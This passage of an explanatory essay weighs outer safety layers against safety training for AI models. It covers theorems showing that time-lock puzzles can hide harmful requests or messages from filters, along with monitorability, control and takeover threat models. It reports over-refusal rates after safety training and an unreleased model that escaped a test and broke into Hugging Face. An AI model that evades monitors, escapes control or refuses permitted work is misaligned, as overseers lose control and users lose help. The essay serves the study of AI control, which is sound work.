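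A provider could restore the guarantee by approving every possible combination of requests and answers in advance. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. It would lose almost everything that makes it useful. They prefer the methods of computer security, such as deciding which users and data sources to trust and restricting what untrusted ones can affect. Verified-access programmes and CaMeL's labels take a broadly similar approach.

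### What if the filter has less computing power than the model?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The filter's developers can test the model as much as they like but can't see its weights. The filter must run significantly faster than the model and accept nearly all innocent prompts, of which there are a great many. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

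The proof assumes that "time-lock puzzles" exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer faster. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. A classical theorem lets them replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the two primes have hundreds of digits and the number of squarings is enormous. The shortcut remains quick, but anyone without the primes has no known way to avoid doing the squarings one after another.

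In the proof, Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. They also construct a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't detect that the prompt contains one.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is artificial, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Still, the theorem shows only that prompt filters can't protect every possible model, not that filters often fail on the models people use. A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle itself, unless the model and the malicious user share a secret. Ball and colleagues prove a separate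 result for that case.

A filter that reads answers has another advantage. The model has already solved the puzzle by the time it responds, so the filter can detect an obviously harmful answer. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a different theorem about answers. For any harmless model, there is another model whose answers are harmful, but no practical filter can tell them apart from the harmless model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

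This theorem depends on a definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to. In the proof, an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden message that would take far longer to unlock than any practical filter could run. Ball and colleagues give the more realistic example of a complex cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. They concede that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't apply to a program that counts a shop's records.

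They also consider layers that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. If a watermark can survive every edit the layer is allowed to make, a hidden request can too. This result depends on such a watermark existing, and it doesn't cover a layer that can change the prompt more drastically.

The table shows which kinds of protection these theorems do not rule out. "Ruled out" means no filter of that kind can work in every case.

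| Possibility | Glukhov and colleagues, on answers | Ball and colleagues, on prompts | Ball and colleagues, on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low failure rate on ordinary models and requests | Open | Open | Open |
| A filter as strong as the model | Ruled out | Open, unless the model and user share a secret | Ruled out |
| A filter that reads both prompt and answer | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| A filter that reads the model's internal state | Open | Open | Open |
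| A layer that limits what actions can do | Open | Open | Open |

The last row is important for agents. A gate that allows payments only to approved accounts will stop a payment to a thief, whatever is written on the invoice, because the check doesn't depend on detecting any hidden meaning.

All these theorems also require the filter to let some good text through, because a filter that blocked everything would be perfectly secure. They therefore limit how far a text filter can guarantee safe output while preserving the AI's full capability.

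Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Sawaf concludes almost the opposite, arguing that a system that judges itself has no independent standpoint, so if it drifts, its evaluation drifts too. Both could be partly right, since an outside filter may be unable to detect some harms and an inside one may share the faults it is meant to detect. That would be a reason to both align the model and check it from outside.

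### A weak overseer or an untrusted one

In the forum discussion *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, the original poster suggests training a small AI to be aligned and wrapping it around a language model. The wrapper would handle all contact with the world and use the model for most of the intellectual work. It could also learn about human values by querying the model. The poster says they don't know how to train such a wrapper, or how likely the model would be to take control of it.

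One commenter replies that some actions have effects too complex and subtle for people to judge. If the wrapper can't understand those effects either, it can't steer the model away from harm. If it can understand them, it must be superhuman itself, and the alignment problem has only moved from the model to the wrapper.

Ball and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want to use a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then need the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a system might be excellent at judging plans without being able to carry them out.

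The dilemma is also less severe when checking is easier than producing. Finding two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. An overseer that can multiply doesn't have to improve as the AI gets better at finding factors. But many important questions have no quick check. No calculation can confirm that a ten-year business plan will do no harm, and a misaligned AI could hide its bad work where checking is hardest.

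Formal proofs make more complicated claims easy to check. The AI writes out a proof in enough detail for a small program to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. This check is mechanical and doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it works equally well for a superhuman AI, as long as the program has no exploitable bugs.

Suppose the shop runs a merge script only if it comes with a proof that it never deletes a record. The checker then only has to check that proof, not decide whether every possible script is safe, so it avoids the difficulty raised by Rice's theorem. But it will reject some safe scripts because nobody has supplied a proof. The proof also covers only what someone has managed to state formally, so a script can provably keep every record and still merge two different customers.

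The commenter who posed the dilemma still thought the wrapper could be useful, because it might let people use slightly more capable AIs without catastrophe. "Delay is valuable!" they wrote. The original poster hoped the wrapper would need to work for only one step, with an AI somewhat better than the best human researchers, which could then help align its successor. Someone else doubted that reaching very high capability in small steps would help much, and another person feared that the first such AIs would face pressure to build more capable ones before anyone had made that safe.

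### Could a layer that delays failure make it worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, give an argument that delay could be harmful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

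Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest defining one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

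It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

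Outer layers seem to fit the third premise fairly well. The safeguards around Fable 5, for instance, made it easier to deploy a more powerful model widely.

The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose that AI gains one level of power each year, that a failure at level *n* does *n*² units of harm, and that an outer layer reduces the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10%. The table shows the expected results over 20 years, counting the harm as zero if no failure occurs.

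| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure each year | 50% | 10% |
| Harm from the first failure | 6 | 70 |
| Harm from all failures | 1,435 | 287 |

The layer makes the first failure almost twelve times as harmful on average but cuts total harm by four fifths. The climber argument has some force if people would stop developing powerful AI after the first failure, because the harm from that failure is then what matters. If they would continue, total harm matters more and the layer is clearly worth having.

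Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies based on consequences beyond the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. They answer that AI is less predictable than the terrorist in this example. A small early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. An AI that seems safe might also attract more investment and make the final catastrophe come sooner. But they agree that such cases require careful judgement about the overall consequences.

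They use "optimism" to mean the view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so failure isn't certain. They doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices. Safety also requires ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do great damage without any. Using AI's growing abilities to improve safety might help, but the balance between protection and danger would fluctuate, and failure could follow if danger exceeded protection even briefly.

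The remaining reply is mitigation, which means accepting that failures will happen and trying to make them less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is often harder than causing it. They also warn that mitigation could make the timing of failures more variable. In the illustration above, a failure that is certain to happen at level 5 does 25 units of harm, but one that is equally likely to happen at level 2 or level 8 does 34 on average, even though the average level is the same.

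However, they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they might help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall. Some outer layers are more like handles than chalk. A filter that screens for dangerous answers does nothing more once it has missed one, but a gate that limits an agent to £2,000 of payments a day still limits the damage when the agent goes wrong. As long as the AI can't get around the gate, it weakens the link between how powerful the AI is and how much harm its failure does.

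An outer layer can also keep a record of what it stops. If a gate blocks several attempts to wipe a database, the developers may learn from its log much of what they would otherwise have learned from an accident. This will help only if they investigate the attempts rather than just take them as evidence that the gate works.

In brief online comments on Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader asked whether it assumes its conclusion. Another objected that it overlooks pausing AI development, which they saw as the main safety measure people in the field were advocating. A third agreed with the paper and said that their own alignment proposals were vulnerable to its criticism. The argument doesn't seem to apply to a pause, because a pause doesn't help AI become more powerful before it fails. But that does little to support an outer layer that people adopt to keep deploying stronger models.

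### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

The gap between an AI and its overseer depends partly on how much the overseer can see. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what the system is doing and whether that matches what they intended.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change, and the institute warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this had started to happen. In the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

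OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines whether overseers can rely on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Its researchers likewise expect this to become harder as models grow more intelligent, though they describe their measures as imperfect.

These results make the choice between a weak overseer and an untrusted one more pressing, though they don't show that monitoring has stopped working. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI to monitor another, which means many overseers are already powerful systems that somebody has to trust.

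When a monitor loses useful information, the minimum rate of false positives that Ray described generally rises. The developer then has to accept more missed harm, more legitimate work blocked for users, or both.

### Letting bad work through or holding good work back

If an overseer lets through every output it can't follow, some bad outputs will reach the user. If it withholds them all instead, the system's upper-bound capability will fall to the level of the best work the overseer can assess.

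The table gives invented figures for 100 outputs from an AI about as capable as its overseer and 100 from one far more capable. In both cases, the overseer makes no mistakes about the work it can understand.

| | AI close to the overseer | AI far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the overseer can follow | 85 good, 5 bad | 28 good, 2 bad |
| Outputs it can't follow | 9 good, 1 bad | 67 good, 3 bad |
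| Bad outputs delivered if it passes what it can't follow | 1 | 3 |
| Good outputs withheld if it blocks what it can't follow | 9 | 67 |

The more capable AI produces slightly fewer bad outputs in total, but either policy now has a larger downside. The strict policy is especially wasteful, because the overseer withholds most of the good work, probably including the best outputs, since these are likely to be the hardest to follow.

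Go provides a real example of good work that experts struggled to assess. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. A professional assigned to correct AlphaGo's errors might well have replaced that move with a more conventional one. An overseer that only enforced the rules of Go would have allowed the move, but it would also have allowed any bad move that was legal.

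Whether to trust work that the overseer can't follow depends on why it might be bad. If the AI makes only honest mistakes, a long record of good results is a reason to let it continue. That record is much weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

The overseer can sometimes avoid the choice by making the work easier to assess. It can ask the AI for a formal proof, or for a longer solution made of smaller steps. It can also try the output where failure does little damage, as when the shop runs a script on a copy of its database. Ball and colleagues suggest that in some situations, carrying out an action may be the only way to judge its harm. A trial can provide evidence of harm if its effects are reversible and appear soon enough, but a plan whose harm takes ten years to appear would pass a one-month trial.

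People are more likely to notice when an outer layer lets a harmful output through than when it blocks an unusually good one. If a bad script destroys the shop's records, the accountants will complain. If the overseer rejects an unusually good script because it can't follow it, the shop gets an ordinary one and has no reason to think anything is missing. To measure that loss, someone would have to judge the rejected scripts, which the overseer wasn't able to do.

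## Is this a way out of the trade-off between capability and control?

An overseer that blocks outputs it can't understand loses some of the AI's best work, while one that allows them accepts more risk. This trade-off predates language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides methods for preventing an advanced AI from causing a disaster into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

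### Where do outer layers fit?

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes several forms of capability control:

- Boxing, or confinement, keeps the AI's contact with the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its own interest.
- Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

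Boxing and stunting both make an AI less useful. An AI with no contact with the world can't help anyone, so every box must allow some contact. Bostrom thinks it is hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while leaving it useful, and a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a milder restriction, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. It could design a bridge, for example, but people would have to build it. We lose little capability this way if we only want answers, but a lot if we want an agent to run a warehouse. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An answer can still persuade someone to do harm, as in the earlier case of the agent that talks a user into paying a false invoice.

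The reading guide objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, when we want a safe way to use its full capacity. Meanwhile, someone less careful might build an uncontrolled AI that overtakes the controlled one. But the guide says this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shares our goals.

A layer that blocks outputs is a form of capability control, but it limits only what the AI delivers, not its latent capability. An action gate works like a box with a guarded opening. Fable 5 briefly had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers about AI development, which was closer to stunting.

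Repair doesn't fit so neatly into either of Bostrom's categories. A commenter on the guide argues that an agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it. We can therefore change its behaviour by changing its goal or its reasoning, and changing its reasoning may mean making it more capable. A retry with useful feedback improves the agent's reasoning. When the layer reports that 312 records vanished, the coding assistant can use that information to write a better script.

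An edit alters the script after the assistant has finished, so it doesn't change the assistant's goal or reasoning. It can preserve nearly all of the assistant's good work, but an assistant whose goal was to corrupt the records still has that goal, so the layer must also catch its next attempt.

### Floor against ceiling

We can draw the trade-off as a curve, with the floor on the horizontal axis and the ceiling on the vertical. Each setting of a layer gives one point. The bare model is at the top left, with the highest ceiling and the lowest floor, and a layer that blocks everything is at the bottom right. The curve joins the settings that give the highest ceiling for each floor.

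The figures below are invented. The share of harmful attempts that the layer stops is a rough measure of the floor, and the best score a user can reach on permitted tasks is the ceiling.

| Harmful attempts stopped | Ceiling with older layer | Ceiling with better layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no layer) | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 84 | 90 |
| 99% | 70 | 86 |
| 100% (blocks everything) | 0 | 0 |

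If a developer makes the older layer stricter, so that it stops 99% of attempts instead of 95%, they move along the same trade-off curve and lose 14 points. If they instead switch to the better layer and still stop 95% of attempts, they move to a better curve and gain 6 points.

Both curves begin with a flat stretch, where the floor rises and the ceiling stays at 90. This stretch extends to a floor of at least 80% for the older layer and at least 95% for the better one. People who think outer layers are a way out of the trade-off have to show that the flat stretch extends as far as the floor we need, not just that a lenient layer leaves the ceiling unchanged. Sceptics have to show that the curve has started to fall by that point for every layer anyone could build, since a filter that hurts chemists may just be badly designed.

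The answer probably depends on the task. The database gates that Reddy and colleagues tested improved both compliance and task success. Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers improved the trade-off between capability and control for most users. But on dual-use requests, a filter that reads only the text must trade one for the other, because it lacks information about the person asking.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes making such comparisons exact by first fixing a safety target, meaning a test and a tolerated failure rate, and then measuring the capability lost in reaching it. If the target in the table is 99%, the older layer lowers capability by 20 points and the better one by 4. The paper also considers how the burden of meeting the target grows with capability. Suppose the burden is proportional to *N*^α, where *N* measures capability. If α is below 1, the burden grows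 more slowly than capability. If α is 1.5, doubling capability multiplies the burden by about 2.8, so a method that is practical today may not be for a later model.

### What does safety training cost?

The main alternative to an outer layer is to train the model itself to behave well, which is roughly what Bostrom means by motivation selection. This training has its own alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in the model's score on general tests, Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), where Φ is the score and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training.

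In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of responses, DirectRefusal, which had a short fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which had long reasoning. They then tested the models on maths and science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

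| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less but also removed far fewer harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on hard science questions by 8 points, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. That result lies inside the trade-off curve, since leaving the model alone would have been better on both measures.

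The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate step. But their measure of harm is broad. One of their example questions asks for a Spanish swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but no longer produced the right word, so the training had made it less capable without improving its behavior.

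Later research suggests that much of the loss came from how the models were trained. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute it to the training examples, which usually come from another model and don't resemble what the model being trained would write. They had the model rephrase the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites, keeping the original example wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task.

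Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training steps instead. Each step moves the weights in a direction *s* that improves safety. If *r* is the direction that improves reasoning and the two conflict (*s*·*r* < 0), the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*,

which removes the part of *s* that harms reasoning. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−2, 3), the corrected step is (0, 3). It drops the backward movement of 2 and keeps the sideways movement of 3.

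The two papers used different tests, so the rows below are comparable only within each paper.

| Training | Safety score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 7B model, ordinary DirectRefusal | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B model, rephrased DirectRefusal | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7B model | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14B model | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

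Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores support this, but some individual scores fell. The 7B model's score on one of the two coding tests dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, and small gains on other tests made up less than half of that loss. The mathematical guarantee applies only to small steps and to the mix of reasoning problems used in training, so it doesn't protect every skill.

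Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts, many of which look harmful, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples lowered the rate to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The model could still solve hard problems but declined to help more often. This is the same kind of loss as a filter's false positives, and maths and coding tests would not reveal it.

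Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of capability is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, and reports that even the methods that reduce it leave a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved alignment by adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data, with only a marginal effect on general abilities.

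### Inside or outside the weights?

Safety training can affect unrelated tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,000 refusals lowered the model's score on a set of maths problems from 91.6% to 48.8%. An outer layer leaves an answer alone unless a checker flags it, which is why Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 so closely on ordinary programming. Outer layers have this advantage by default, though better training methods have narrowed it.

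External layers are also easier to reverse than safety training. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier without touching the weights, and it can apply a more lenient policy to verified users than to others. A developer can undo safety training by going back to an earlier copy of the weights, but that also removes the training's benefits. Relaxing the training instead may not undo the damage. In experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that pushing alignment training too far caused losses that weren't recovered afterwards.

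Training has the advantage over an external layer if that layer is removed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have the model without its classifiers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had judged that version too great a cyber risk to release publicly. An outer layer therefore protects against misuse only while the weights are secure. Trained behaviour would remain in the stolen weights, but people who hold a model's weights can remove its safety training, as Bianco (2026) notes in *The safety penalty*.

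The two approaches may be more similar than they look. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training more readily changes a model's tendency to refuse than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Xie and colleagues' finding that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals fits this idea. If the hypothesis is right, a trained refusal is partly a filter stored in the weights. But *EvalSafetyGap* warns that the evidence doesn't show that safety as a whole works this way.

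Bostrom expected people to combine control methods. *Superintelligence 14* quotes him as asking which set of methods is best given the situation. Outer layers and training complement each other fairly well. Training can reduce how often the layer has to intervene, and may change the aims of a model that would otherwise hide its faults from the checker. The layer can enforce exact rules even if the training failed.

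### Is a well-behaved model enough?

Li and colleagues argue that training could never replace runtime control, however well it worked. Training makes a model likely to behave well on average. It doesn't give anyone the power to stop the model when instructions conflict, an attacker interferes or a long task goes wrong. They want developers to treat "controllability" as a goal of its own, and they list five requirements:

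- Control signals override the agent's ordinary task.
- People can interrupt a dangerous course of action in time.
- The controls bind the agent while it is running.
- A restriction stays in force over many steps.
- People can inspect the control decisions.

Their experiment shows why persistence matters. The added safety skills barely helped when an agent could reach a forbidden goal through a series of innocent-looking steps. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rate fell only from 93% to 90%. Li and colleagues observe that agents often treated a control signal as a preference expressed in conversation.

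Li and colleagues didn't build or test the full architecture they propose, so their experiment doesn't show that it works. Their benchmark also consists entirely of high-risk tasks, so it measures worst-case behavior but not upper-bound capability.

The definition does address upper-bound capability, since it requires a controllable system to preserve "ordinary utility" when there are no control signals. But a false positive is itself a control signal, so a layer that wrongly stopped half of an agent's legitimate work could satisfy it, as long as the agent worked normally the rest of the time. To rule that out, the definition would also need to limit mistaken signals, which is the transparency requirement from computer security.

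### When a poor layer holds back the whole model

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay was to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though he opposes stopping AI development.

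The release pause amounts to blocking an entire model because the layer around it isn't good enough. Suppose a new model would score 80 on customers' permitted work and the current one scores 60. If filters wrongly sent 10% of that work to the current model, the average score would be 78, a loss of 2 points. If the developer instead withholds the new model because it thinks the filters are too weak, the score stays at 60, a loss of 20 points. Most of that loss falls on people whose requests no filter would have flagged.

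Whether an outer layer reduces capability depends partly on what would happen without it. Apart from helping through feedback and retries, a layer can at best match the bare model. But if the developer won't release the bare model, as with Mythos 5, the public's alternative is an older model, and even a clumsy layer that makes release possible raises the best result people can get. This argument holds only if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model.

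Amodei wants the law to impose a similar condition on everyone. As Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, a developer with better safeguards could offer the public a more capable model.

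### The commercial pull towards fewer refusals

Customers, however, push developers to make models refuse less. Bianco, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. In his example from July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. The switch delayed its response.

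Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model ready. He thinks such models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make refusals worth tolerating. If many customers follow his advice, a developer that blocks too much will lose business. This is a commercial version of the concern in the reading guide that a controlled AI will lose out to an uncontrolled one.

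A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by building a better classifier or by loosening the threshold. Loosening the threshold is quicker, but it lets more attacks through, and much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. Customers complain to the developer about wrongful refusals, while the victim of a missed attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

The earlier rule for blocking shows how large this effect could be. It set the cutoff at about a 0.1% chance of harm when the harm was a thousand times the benefit. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of that harm would set the cutoff at about 1%, so it would answer requests up to ten times as likely to be harmful.

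Other pressures work against this. Amodei accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but says that good safety practices also attract recruits, which leads rival companies to copy them. Investors didn't seem to object to the November delays either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although share prices don't reliably show what investors think of one decision. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 also shows that a company may choose to block more than its customers would like.

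Customers can count refusals, but usually only the developer can estimate how many harmful requests get through. If a company announces that its filter now refuses half as many legitimate requests, it is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether the filter has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones or just lets more of both through.

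## What evidence would distinguish correction from a limit on capability?

To tell whether a governance layer corrects a model or merely limits it, we need tests that would give different results in each case, not just refusal counts.

Kumar and colleagues' no-free-lunch hypothesis is hard to refute because they count delay as a drawback and every check takes some time. A more informative test would measure how external governance affects the best results users can get, and would measure delay separately.

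| Test | If the layer corrects | If the layer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights and tasks, with and without the layer | It gains many answers and loses few | It loses many, even if the average rises |
| Hardest tasks, and best of many tries | The best results match the bare model's | Hard tasks suffer most, and more tries don't help |
| Results by domain | Losses are small everywhere | Some domains lose much of their capability |
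| Random intervention, a weaker model alone, and the bare model with the same extra time | The layer beats all three | At least one does as well |
| Attackers who adapt to the layer | The worst outputs stay better at the same threshold | Keeping them better costs more and more good work |
| A stronger model with the same layer | The best results rise with the model | The best results level off |

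A layer can get different verdicts in different areas, for instance by correcting ordinary programming and limiting virology.

### Counting answers gained and lost

Suppose a model with no governance layer gets 700 of 1,000 permitted tasks right, including 100 of the hardest 200. Layers A and B each correct 120 wrong answers, none of them on the hardest tasks. Layer A also makes 10 right answers wrong, two of them on the hardest tasks, while Layer B makes 90 wrong, all on the hardest tasks.

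| Tasks right | Bare model | With layer A | With layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 700 | 810 | 730 |
| Easier 800 | 600 | 712 | 720 |
| Hardest 200 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

Both layers raise the average, and B does slightly better than A on the easier tasks. But B removes nine tenths of the model's successes on the hardest ones. B might be a reviewer that fixes routine mistakes and replaces any solution it can't follow with a conventional one. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that both layers correct the model.

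McNemar's test, from 1947, is a standard way to judge such counts. It ignores every task on which the two systems agree, because those tasks don't show which system is better. Let *b* be the number of answers lost and *c* the number gained. If the layer made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For layer A the value is 110²/130, or about 93. For layer B it is 30²/210, or about 4.3, so the test rates B as a significant improvement overall. On the hardest tasks alone, B's value is 90²/90 = 90, which is overwhelming evidence of harm.

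Layer A lost two hard tasks and gained none. That is too few for the formula, but we can calculate the *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the layer makes no difference) directly. It is 0.5, because two fair coins land the same way up half the time. This is no evidence of a loss, but it doesn't rule one out. With 2 of 100 hard successes lost, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. A developer claiming that a layer preserves the best results should state in advance how large a loss would matter and test enough hard tasks to rule out a loss of that size.

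When counts are small, the result can also depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour the mid-*p* version over the exact version, which is overly cautious. The mid-*p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result. For five losses and no gains, the exact *p*-value is 0.063 and the mid-*p* value is 0.031, so the loss is significant at the usual 5% level only under the mid-*p* version.

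Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted McNemar's test to check whether methods that make language models cheaper to run also make them worse. They show that in typical conditions, researchers who treat the scores before and after the change as independent overestimate the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, so real losses can be mistaken for noise. With the paired test and about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points.

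They also found that rerunning the same model, or running it on different hardware or software, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers between right and wrong. On 1,000 tasks, that would be 13 to 28 changes, roughly half of them losses. This variation alone could explain Layer A's ten losses. A good experiment therefore runs the bare model twice, to see how many answers it gains and loses without any layer.

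Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. The test randomly swaps the two systems' scores within each task many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. This would suit the 66 tasks on which Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, since each task's score is a success rate over several runs.

### Hard tasks and many tries

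Once models solve nearly all the easy tasks in a test, those tasks can't show much about upper-bound capability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that only the hardest tasks then distinguish one system from another.

Testers should choose the hard tasks before they run the experiment, and base the choice on more than a single run. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports how models did on 2,365 questions under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The reliability of a single set-up in identifying the difficult questions was at most 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and close to zero for some models. Defining the hard tasks as those the bare model has just failed would be worse still, because the model would probably get some of them right by chance on a second run without the layer, and the same chance improvement in a run with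 the layer would be mistaken for correction.

Repeated tries can show whether a layer's mistakes are random. Suppose the model alone has a 10% chance of solving each hard task on any try, and two layers each block half of its good answers. One layer blocks them at random, while the other blocks every good answer on half of the tasks and none on the rest.

| Tries per task | Bare model | Random blocking | Same tasks always blocked |
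|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

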